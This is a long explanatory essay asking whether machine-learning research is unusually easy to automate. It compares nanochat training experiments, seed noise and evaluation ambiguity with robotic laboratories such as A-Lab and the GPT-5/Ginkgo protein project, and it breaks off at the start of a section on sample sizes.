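# Digital experiments and full observability: is machine learning research unusually easy to automate?

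## What a machine learning experiment consists of

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Research in the field is mostly experimental. Someone has an idea for training a better or cheaper model, changes the training program, runs it, and measures the resulting model. AI systems now do part of this work themselves. Many people expect them to take over AI research sooner and more completely than research in chemistry or biology. They reason that an AI experiment is already a computer program and needs no laboratory work. How well that reasoning holds depends on what such an experiment involves in practice.

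In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how they work. They described a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results. They said that thinking up hypotheses took relatively little of a project's time, while writing and debugging code took a great deal, even for senior people. The interviews predate today's coding agents, but the loop has stayed much the same.

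### One experiment from start to finish

A small example comes from nanochat, an open-source project in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trains language models on a modest budget. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Training starts from random weights. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. One complete execution of this program is called a training run.

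Contributors to nanochat compete to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in the shortest training time. Training the original took a week and cost about $43,000. Karpathy wrote in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that by January 2026, matching it took three hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $73.

In early February 2026, the question was whether a larger model might train better with larger batches. Karpathy had tuned nanochat's batch size, about half a million tokens, on a model with 12 layers, but the model he was now using to match GPT-2 had 26.

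To find out, Karpathy changed the recipe. A recipe is everything the researcher chooses for a training run: the model's architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into weight changes) and settings such as the batch size. He made the change with two options in the command that launches the program, which he published in nanochat's *Leaderboard*. One option doubled the batch to 1,048,576 tokens, and the other cut the training text by about 3%.

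A run also involves randomness. The program uses a pseudo-random number generator to set the starting weights and the order of the training text, and a number called the seed determines the generator's output. A recipe and a seed together nearly specify a run. In *rig training logs*, an archive of 342 small training runs from 2026, both fit in a file name. For example, "500m-20tpp-bs128-lr2e-8-s1337" means a model with 500 million weights, 20 tokens of training text per weight, batches of 128 sequences, a learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) of 2 to the power −8, and seed 1337.

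During a run, the program can write checkpoints to disk, which are saved states from which training can resume. The batch-size run saved only one, at the end, but researchers who want to study training itself keep more. The series of small nanochat models that includes *d12 optimized 286m seed1* covers three sizes with eight seeds each. Its maker saved checkpoints during the main part of each run, when the learning rate is constant, and then started separate final phases from them, in which the learning rate falls. Forking means starting two or more continuations from the same checkpoint and making them differ in a chosen respect.

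The batch-size run finished after two hours and 45 minutes. It compares with the previous record, from three days earlier, as follows.

| | February 2, 2026 | February 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per batch | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |
| Training tokens per weight | 8.5 | 8.25 |
| Steps | 14,889 | 7,226 |
| Training time | 2.91 hours | 2.76 hours |
| Validation loss (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.74504 | 0.74645 |
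| CORE score (higher is better) | 0.2578 | 0.2602 |

Validation loss is the model's average prediction error on text not used in training. CORE is a downstream evaluation, meaning a test of what the model can do. It averages results from 22 tests in areas such as reading comprehension, common sense and world knowledge. According to a documentation page for the *core metric*, 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect score. GPT-2 scores 0.2565.

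The new recipe won under the contest's rules because it was faster and its CORE score was still above GPT-2's. Karpathy adopted it and wrote a rule that computes the batch size from the number of layers, because he wants changes that work for models of every size. However, validation loss got slightly worse, while CORE got slightly better. The two runs also differ in two settings, so the comparison alone cannot show that the larger batch caused the improvement. Karpathy relied on other experiments for that.

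### Validation loss and bits per byte

To compute a validation loss, a researcher first needs text that the model has never trained on. For example, *Byte Language Models* (2026) and the developers of the OLMo 3 models used the same set of 18,523 documents, which includes web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, computer code and Wikipedia articles. The program runs the model over this text and records the probability that the model gave each actual next token. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's negative log-likelihood, measured in nats. It is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows as the probability shrinks.

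Averaging this quantity per token would be the obvious thing to do, but different models cut text into tokens differently, and a model with long tokens has fewer and harder predictions to make. Researchers therefore often divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters (one byte for an unaccented English letter). *TokEval* (2026), a test suite for tokenizers, the programs that do the cutting, uses the standard formula:

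**bits per byte = total negative log-likelihood in nats ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)**

The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats into bits.

Suppose the validation text is "The cat sat", which is 11 bytes long, and the tokenizer cuts it into three tokens. The model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2. Their negative logarithms are 2.30, 3.00 and 1.61, which add up to 6.91 nats. Dividing by 0.693 × 11 = 7.62 gives about 0.91 bits per byte. If another tokenizer cut the same text into two tokens and the model's total were still 6.91 nats, the loss per token would rise from 2.30 to 3.45, but the bits per byte would stay the same.

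The effect is large for real tokenizers. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest in training very small models, reports that the average token is about 2.4 bytes long with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 bytes with one of 8,192. The contest's starting model scored 1.2244 bits per byte. That score corresponds to about 2.0 nats per token with the small vocabulary and 3.1 with the large one.

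A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, and bits per byte is the number of bits the compressed text would need for each byte of the original. Since a byte holds eight bits, a model that scores 0.746 could in principle compress its validation text to a little over 9% of its size.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends partly on the vocabulary, although Karpathy and many others describe it as independent. For untrained models that give every token the same probability, a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, these models score best with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens, so a comparison between tokenizers gives one of them an advantage before training begins. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out a similar problem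 with comparing languages. A character in the Khmer script typically takes three bytes, so a model that predicts Khmer and English sentences equally well gets a lower, and therefore better, bits-per-byte score on the Khmer.

The batch-size experiment avoids this problem because the tokenizer and validation text stayed the same, but the scores in a list are not always comparable. When nanochat switched to a different training dataset in March 2026, validation loss dropped to 0.71854, and Karpathy warned that this figure was not comparable with the earlier ones because the data had changed.

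### Handing the loop to an agent

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and interprets experiments. In one simple setup, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), an agent works on a reduced version of nanochat. The agent may edit only the file that contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It may not edit the file that contains the data preparation and the evaluation. Every training run lasts five minutes. If validation loss improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it discards the change and tries something else. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

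The fixed time limit makes the experiments comparable however much the agent changes the model, but the results do not carry over to other hardware, since a faster chip completes more training in five minutes. The human writes the instructions, chooses the metric and decides what the agent may change.

Interpreting results is harder to reduce to a rule. One researcher Owen interviewed imagined asking an agent to try a method from a paper and being told that it had failed. The researcher would then have to work out whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake in the code.

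### The supposed advantages and the complications

People who expect early automation of AI research usually point to four properties of its experiments:

- They are code. Karpathy's change of recipe was a matter of editing a command, and an agent that can write programs can do the same.
- Anyone with the code and the data can copy an experiment and rerun it cheaply. The 12-layer nanochat model trains in about five minutes.
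- They need no physical preparation. Nobody has to grow, mix or calibrate anything between one run and the next.
- Every internal quantity is open to inspection. The *rig training logs* contain the loss at every step, along with regular statistics on the weights of each layer and how they change.

Three complications are said to weaken these advantages. One is seed noise, the variation in results when the same recipe runs with different random seeds. It can be as large as the improvements researchers are looking for, so in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company Prime Intellect accepted a research agent's record only on the average of eight runs.

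Hidden nondeterminism can make the same recipe give different results even with the same seed, a spread known as same-seed noise. The rig archive's maker found that moving a run from 8 chips to 16 changed the final loss about as much as a new seed did, though the data were identical. Karpathy ran one nanochat command seven times on one type of machine and got CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268, three of them below GPT-2's. That range is much larger than the 0.002 gain in CORE from the batch-size experiment.

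The remaining complication is ambiguous evaluation, when it is unclear what a score measures or which score to judge by. The disagreement between validation loss and CORE in the batch-size experiment is a mild case, and how well loss predicts ability in general is an open question. But even a single metric can be ambiguous. The model page *DecoderStack d24* lists two scores for one checkpoint on the same validation file, 0.737 and 0.724 bits per byte. The two evaluations differ only in how the program packs documents into the model's input, which affects how much context the model has for each prediction. The gap between these scores is nine times the gap between the two batch-size runs. Evaluations can also use different amounts of text. For another nanochat model, *nanochat d24 base champion*, the final evaluation uses about 21 million tokens, while the training program logs bits per byte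 from a sample one fortieth that size.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

An experiment can be repeated, reproduced or replicated. Repeating a run means that the same team executes the same code again, as Karpathy did with his seven launches. Reproducing a result means that a different team gets it using the original materials. Somebody who rents eight H100 chips, downloads the February version of nanochat and gets a similar training time and CORE score has reproduced the record. Replicating a finding means reaching it with new code or in a new setting, for example by writing a separate training program and finding that larger models again do better with larger batches.

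The distinction matters most when the second attempt fails. If a team cannot reproduce a result, the likely causes are missing materials, different hardware or noise, whereas a failed replication may mean that the result was real but held only for the original setup.

The definitions of reproduction and replication follow *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) from ACM, the professional society for computing, except that ACM requires independently developed materials for a replication, so a new setting alone would not count. ACM also asks for agreement "with stated precision", so a reproduction need not match the original to the last digit, but someone has to specify how close it must be. The older ACM policy, which Ferro and Kelly describe in *SIGIR Initiative to Implement ACM Artifact Review and Badging*, already had repeatability as a separate term. Until 2020, ACM used reproduction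 and replication the other way round, so readers of older papers may confuse them.

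## The argument from the nature of the experiments, compared with robotic laboratories

People reason from the properties of these experiments to the early automation of AI research in roughly five steps:

1. An AI system that can write and launch programs can carry out the whole of a machine learning experiment.
2. Because reruns are cheap, the system can try many ideas and quickly see which ones work.
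3. The experiment produces a score, such as validation loss, which a program computes, so nobody has to judge the result.
4. Most AI research consists of such experiments and the engineering around them.
5. AI systems will therefore take over AI research sooner and more completely than sciences that depend on physical work.

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the speed of this kind of research to "frictionless reproducibility", which combines three practices. Researchers share their data, share their code in a form that others can rerun exactly, and compete in challenges that have a public dataset, an agreed measure of performance and a leaderboard. Scientists have wanted this for decades, and online services have now made it nearly effortless. Donoho thinks machine learning has adopted these practices more fully than any other field. A researcher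 can start running another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, and often a script can do all the work.

Donoho's argument is awkward support for forecasts of automated research, since he was writing against talk of an AI singularity. He credits the speed of progress in machine learning to practices that any field based on computation can adopt. He thinks these practices could have produced many of the same improvements even if deep learning had never taken off in 2012. He says progress is notably slower where one of the practices is missing. In the Netflix Prize, for example, teams competed on shared data but did not widely share their code. Other fields share data and code but have no challenge to focus many people on improving one measure. Even when an experiment is a program, somebody has to create a score and persuade others to use it.

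Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that most AI research is work machines can do. He sees a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. In his account, the field mostly advances when people take a working system, make it bigger, fix what breaks and make it bigger again. He considers ideas as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, rare. Much of the remaining work, in his view, is running known experiments with different settings.

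Clark's evidence comes largely from benchmarks. In CORE-Bench, an agent installs and runs the code from a published paper and answers questions about the output. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Another task is to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

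A program can score both tasks, so they are better evidence about engineering than about research as a whole. Clark accepts this distinction. He writes that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that nobody yet knows how much of AI research it can automate. In May he thought AI could not yet invent radically new ideas.

Some doubts about the argument concern how much is left to find. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, predicts automation soon but gives these doubts weight. It cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency at a leading AI company improves by about 400% a year. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many would bring 4,000% a year. The essay calls this unlikely, because people may already be finding most of the gains worth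 having. In that case, a huge automated workforce might raise the figure only to 800%, or even 480%. The essay also describes the models of the time as poor at generating interesting hypotheses. And companies would still have to decide which projects get scarce computing power, which involves a lot of argument between people.

Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, says in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* that intelligence, not the number of experiments, limits most Nobel-level discoveries in biology. Whether this is also true of AI depends on how much of the field's progress comes from rare insights rather than many small gains. Clark says small gains would be enough to keep AI advancing, though more slowly.

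Robotic laboratories are a test of the argument because they remove much of the manual work from a physical science. If manual work were the main obstacle, these laboratories should produce reliable findings with little human help.

### What the robots took over

Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, describe Adam, an early robot scientist that studied baker's yeast. Adam's software looked for "orphan" enzymes, which nobody had matched to a gene. It then searched a database for similar enzymes in other species, found the genes that encode them, and proposed that similar genes in yeast did the same job. To test a proposal, robot arms took yeast strains from a freezer, grew them in a rich medium, moved cells to a second medium and grew them again. No test could finish until the yeast had grown twice. Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day, and people only had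 to restock supplies and remove waste.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12, according to results from 2009. But researchers found that the literature already contained strong evidence for six of the 12. Adam's database was incomplete, so its software could not identify these results as old. Adam also found three genes that together code for one orphan enzyme, a new result that researchers confirmed by hand.

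A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Machine learning models trained on published papers proposed the ingredients and temperatures. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If less than half of the product was the target compound, another algorithm used the results so far to propose a new synthesis.

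Heating took most of the time. Mixing took nine minutes and an X-ray scan took eight, but a sample spent more than two hours warming slowly to 300°C and another four hours at its final temperature. It then had to cool. To compensate, the laboratory heated as many as 32 samples at once in four furnaces.

People loaded the powders and containers by hand, cleaned the X-ray sample holders and dealt with faults. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* gives an average fault rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half. Faults still happen in 2026. According to Scientific American, when a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder bottle stops the work at night, a graduate student gets an alert and can log in from bed to try to fix it.

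OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a general-purpose language model instead of specialised algorithms. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), draws the same contrast as the argument about AI research, between mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate ideas without touching the physical world, and biology, where they need a laboratory. GPT-5, running in San Francisco, designed mixtures of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots in Boston prepared and tested the mixtures and sent back the data.

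According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the project took two months and tested more than 36,000 mixtures. GPT-5 needed about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and propose new experiments, and there were only several cycles, so its work must have been a very small part of the two months. The resulting mixture made the protein 40% more cheaply than the best published method. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the project's preprint, also reports 27% more protein per litre.

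The best-known error in this project was a design error. When the team gave GPT-5 access to new ingredients, it included so many that the calculated amount of water was negative. Ginkgo's technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway in a slightly larger volume, which kept the project moving but left the ingredients a little more dilute than designed. A simple software check could have caught the problem, much as a training program stops with an error if someone enters an impossible setting.

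### The dispute over A-Lab's compounds

A-Lab's worst problem came to light only after publication, when Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (March 2024) that the lab had made no new materials.

Their main objection concerns disorder in crystals. The atoms in a crystal sit at sites that repeat in a regular pattern. In an ordered compound, each kind of metal atom has its own sites, while in a disordered one, two metals share the same sites at random. Disorder is very common but hard to model on a computer. A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures that represents every compound as ordered. As a result, a compound the database lists as unknown can be an ordered version of one that chemists have long known in its disordered form. The two forms can look nearly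 identical in an X-ray measurement.

Leeman and colleagues think this happened with about two thirds of the compounds. Five of them were oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal, and chemists had described the disordered versions in the 1980s. These compounds are related to the pigment Naples yellow, and the ancient Egyptians used variants of it.

The critics looked most closely at 36 compounds that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes, and they found at least one error in 35 of the analyses:

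| Error | Compounds affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The team compared the sample with a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the metals are ordered, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated analysis was at the level of a complete novice. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, had replied to an earlier version of the criticism in December 2023. He posted further data in support of the results and agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do without such help.

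In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel". After reanalysing the X-ray data by hand, they confirmed 36 compounds and called four inconclusive. They dropped one more because they had included it in the software's training data by mistake.

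The critics were right about novelty. The disagreement over identification is harder to settle, partly because the two sides use different standards. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as a success if it produces either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version of it. Leeman and colleagues ask for evidence of the exact structure the database predicted. Even by the team's own standard, the data could not support four of the 40 successes that A-Lab's software reported.

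The critics found faults in the choice of targets and the reading of the X-ray patterns, not in the robots' handling of powders. Both of those jobs were already digital. The problem can also occur without a robot. Juelsholt's *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* reports the same confusion in a compound that Microsoft used to demonstrate MatterGen, an AI model that proposes new materials. Making an experiment digital therefore removes one source of error but leaves others, which can be harder to notice. A spilled sample stops the laboratory, but A-Lab continued after a wrong identification and used it to choose the next experiment.

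### What code still adds

Machine learning keeps some advantages over even the best robotic laboratory, and the largest may be flexibility. In a blog post about laboratory automation, Carroll recalls buying a fresh coconut as a new doctoral student and cracking it open in the laboratory. The water contains substances that help plant cells regrow their walls, and harsh processing ruins it. Carroll argues that biology involves an enormous number of such procedures, each rare and awkward. Companies automate common procedures because the volume justifies building a machine. Carroll expects the rest to be automated only once robots can do skilled manual work in general, such as plumbing.

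A-Lab also ran into this limit. Of the 17 targets it originally failed to make, 11 involved slow reactions. A chemist would normally respond by grinding the sample again, or by heating it for longer or at a higher temperature, but A-Lab's algorithm could not choose these steps. When the researchers ground some of the samples again by hand and heated them further, they obtained two more of the targets. An agent in a machine learning experiment has fewer limits of this kind. It can train for longer or add a new step halfway through by editing the program. The same coding ability works for almost any experiment in the field, so researchers do not have to automate each procedure separately.

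A digital experimental setup is also easier to copy than a robotic laboratory, although the gap is narrowing. A-Lab's team built or adapted most of its equipment. For example, they attached a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button. But researchers can now rent a physical laboratory over the internet. Ginkgo opened one in March 2026, with prices from $39 per run.

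Some of the difference in copying comes from habit, as Donoho would predict. To check A-Lab's results, Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from plots in the paper's supplement, which gave them lower-quality data than the original. The corrected paper includes a file of the X-ray data, and nothing about powder chemistry had prevented the team from publishing one the first time.

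The remaining advantage is that machine learning researchers can record everything during a training run. Researchers at A-Lab have known what went into the furnace and what came out, but not which reactions occurred in between. The laboratory is installing a furnace system that will follow the reactions as they happen. This should help answer questions about how compounds form, but it would not necessarily have prevented the dispute, because both sides were looking at the same X-ray patterns.

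### Experiments per day

A simple comparison of speed seems to favour machine learning by a wide margin. A-Lab attempted 58 targets in 17 days, or 3.4 a day. A single GPU, the type of chip that trains machine learning models, can complete 12 five-minute training runs an hour, or 288 a day, which is about 85 times as many.

The result depends heavily on what one counts. The following table adds more figures, including one for Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City whose robots treat and photograph cells in plates with 1,536 tiny wells.

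| What is counted | Reported figure | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab: target compounds attempted | 58 in 17 days | 3.4 |
| A-Lab: syntheses | 355 in 17 days | 21 |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo: mixtures tested | over 36,000 in two months | about 600 |
| Recursion: experiments on cells | up to 2.2 million a week | up to 314,000 |
| One GPU: five-minute training runs | 12 an hour | 288 |
| One GPU: training runs that match GPT-2 | about 22 GPU-hours each | 1.1 |

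A training run is more comparable to a synthesis than to a target, since A-Lab needed about six syntheses per target. Measured per synthesis, the GPU is only 14 times as fast as A-Lab. Ginkgo's robots tested mixtures at about twice the rate that the GPU completes runs, because they handle many small reactions at once. More GPUs would complete more runs, but the comparison would then be between budgets.

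The five-minute runs also use very little compute. The nanochat run that matched GPT-2 in February took 2.76 hours on eight GPUs, or about 22 GPU-hours. At that rate, one GPU would manage roughly one such run a day, fewer than the number of compounds A-Lab attempted daily, and GPT-2 is far smaller than the models companies now train for commercial use. The figure of 288 runs a day is an upper limit, because it leaves no time between runs for an agent to read the last result and write the next change. If each change needs an average over eight runs, as Prime Intellect required for its records, the GPU can test at most 36 changes a day.

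Most importantly, many experiments can produce few findings. According to the corrected figures, about 30% of A-Lab's 353 syntheses produced their targets. These successes yielded 36 different compounds, none of them new to science if Leeman and colleagues are right. OpenAI and Ginkgo tested 36,000 mixtures and found a cheaper way to make one protein. Similarly, a hundred training runs in one night may yield only a few changes that lower the loss, and only some of those may still help in a larger model.

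The comparison does capture how long a researcher waits for an answer. A-Lab's samples need hours in the furnace, however many furnaces there are. Better chips and software have made it much faster to train a model of a given quality, such as one that matches GPT-2. Ceder says that this kind of speed changes how people think, because they lose interest if they have to wait three months for an answer and ask different questions if they get it quickly.

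### Choosing and interpreting

When experiments become easy to run, researchers spend their time on other work. Carroll noticed that if a machine had done all the gene cloning in that doctorate, the time saved would have gone into microscopy. A-Lab now works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and the people there improve the machines and decide what to test next.

The same would happen in AI research if agents took over only coding and running experiments. Suppose these take up 80% of the time on a project, and choosing experiments and interpreting results take up the other 20%. Even if coding and running experiments became instantaneous, the project would go only five times as fast, and people would spend all their remaining time on choosing and interpreting. Owen's interviewees spent little time on hypotheses only in comparison with their many hours of coding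 and debugging. For a larger speedup, agents would also have to help choose experiments and interpret results.

How well they can do it depends a great deal on the question. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, says that a task like designing the best experiment has no right answer, and that solutions are hard to check as well as hard to find. OpenAI and Ginkgo therefore chose to work with a protein that glows green, which gives a quick and clear signal, and set out to beat a published cost. In Donoho's terms, they had turned a problem in biology into a challenge. A-Lab also had a numerical target, a product that was more than half the desired compound, but its software had to infer that percentage from an X-ray pattern that several compounds could explain.

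Machine learning has many questions of the first kind. An agent that has to lower the validation loss of a small model within five minutes gets a clear answer every time. But the loss is only a piece of evidence about why a change helped, or whether it would help a model a thousand times larger. Someone has to decide what else could explain the result and which experiment would tell the explanations apart.

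## Repeated runs: how much results change with the seed

When a new recipe beats an old one by a small margin, the cause may be a lucky seed. To measure seed noise, researchers run one recipe many times with different seeds. They usually express the spread of the results as a standard deviation, σ. If the results follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs land within one σ of the average.

The problem drew attention early in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten controllers for a simulated running robot, using the same algorithm and settings but a different seed for each. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value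 of 0.0016, meaning that chance should rarely produce so large a gap.

That p-value probably makes the difference look more surprising than it is. The test pooled points from along the learning curves, which are not independent, and there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. The practical lesson still holds, because researchers at the time rarely did more than five runs. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

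### Where the variation comes from

Besides starting weights and data order, results can vary because of dropout, which many training recipes use. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the model does not depend too much on any one part. Results can also vary with the dataset, which is a sample that could have included other images or documents.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured these sources separately on five tasks, such as classifying images and judging whether film reviews are positive. For each source, the researchers did 200 runs in which only that source varied. Data sampling caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. The researchers also repeated the automated search for good settings 20 times per search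 method, and randomness in that search added about as much variance as the starting weights. Overall, the noise was about as large as the typical improvement from one published result to the next.

Comparing two recipes on one fixed dataset, as nanochat's contributors do, removes the noise from data sampling, but the conclusion then applies only to that dataset.

For language models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a small experiment on models with 300 million weights, with five runs in each condition:

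| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

Either source alone produces nearly all the noise. If the two acted independently, their variances would add up, and varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. A likely reason they don't is that each training step builds on the weights left by the step before, so a small difference anywhere can grow until the runs are about as far apart as they would ever get. But five runs give only a rough estimate. The true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, so these data cannot rule out simple addition. Bouthillier and colleagues, with far more runs, also found that the contributions do not add up. Even reruns with the same seed differ a little, by up to 0.0029 in the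 loss in *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026).

When training has several stages, it matters which stage a researcher repeats. In *GSLM2* (2026), researchers first trained an encoder to turn speech into units and then trained a language model on those units. The encoder's seed accounted for between 67% and 98% of the variance, depending on the test, so rerunning only the language model would have missed most of the variance. The researchers also trained eight encoders for each of five recipes and found that the amount of noise depended on the recipe, so a σ measured on one recipe may be wrong for another.

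### How large the noise is in language models

Training a language model from scratch is usually less sensitive to the seed than reinforcement learning. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 complete runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where the loss suddenly spiked during training and scores dropped sharply.

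A team that trained a single model of that size would therefore have had about a one in five chance of getting a bad one, and might have blamed the recipe. Statistics of the weights showed the two bad runs going off course long before their scores fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so stopping early would not have saved much training.

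Studies of larger models use fewer seeds. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights gave very different accuracies on many benchmarks, even when the data order stayed the same and only the starting weights changed. Perplexity, a measure based on the loss, was relatively stable, so seed noise in these experiments was a bigger problem for claims about what a model can do than for claims about its loss.

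The noise also differs between downstream evaluations. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a language model improves if it first trains on artificial strings from a simple formal language. With 3 billion weights and three seeds, the ordinary recipe averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests, and the extra training added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. That gain in the average looks real. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the ordinary recipe's scores varied by 1.6 points between seeds, so these runs don't support a conclusion about grammar.

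Scores also vary with the seed when a trained model answers test questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models that reason in writing before they answer the same mathematics tests 20 times each, without retraining them. These models pick each token at random according to its probabilities, so a new seed produces new answers. On the two smallest tests, scores for the same model varied by 5 to 15 points. One of those tests, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The team recommends averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

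They then retested models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning, all starting from the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The original scored 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Three models called Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15%, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Only DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0%, showed a robust gain across the tests.

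Hochlehnert and colleagues may be a little too strict in places. They count the model STILL-3 as no significant improvement, although it averaged 34.7%, a lead of six points. Averaging ten runs cuts the noise by a factor of about three, so the lead is 2.6 times its standard error. Luck in sampling the answers would rarely produce a lead that large. However, the lead shrank to 1.7 points on the following year's test, so it may depend on the earlier test's 30 questions.

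The study also cannot show how much the results would change if the developers trained their models again, because it includes only one trained model from each. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) examines this variation in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a new purpose. Its researchers compared single runs until they repeated one recipe with different seeds. Results varied between training runs about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests, because that error bar reflects only the limited number of test questions.

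### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two runs can get the same test score and still produce models that behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. For example, one model might recognise cats mainly by their outline and another mainly by their fur. Both would do well on ordinary photographs, so a test on those would not reveal the difference, but one might fail on blurry photographs. The seed determines which of the two models the researcher gets.

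The team trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger and more accurate model, BiT, varying the seed and the way they set the new starting weights. They tested all 80 models on ordinary images from the ImageNet collection and on distorted versions of those images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

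| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on distorted ones. The larger model was more accurate everywhere, but its copies still varied more on every kind of distortion than on ordinary images.

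The seed also matters in practical uses. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. Accuracy varied more between models on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between models for some skin types, but the small number of patients could explain the variation in all cases except one.

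Language models also show this pattern. *PolyPythias* models of the same size, trained with different seeds, had similar accuracy, but their answers often differed. Agreement between two seeds was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Averaging more runs on the same test does not solve this problem, because the test does not measure the relevant property. Researchers have to think of that property and test it separately. If a research agent simply keeps the run with the best score, the seed will largely determine how the model behaves in situations the test does not cover.

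### How many runs a comparison needs

Once researchers know σ, they can calculate how many runs they need to detect a given improvement. Suppose two recipes have the same σ and their true average losses differ by δ. A researcher runs each recipe n times with separate seeds and compares the averages.

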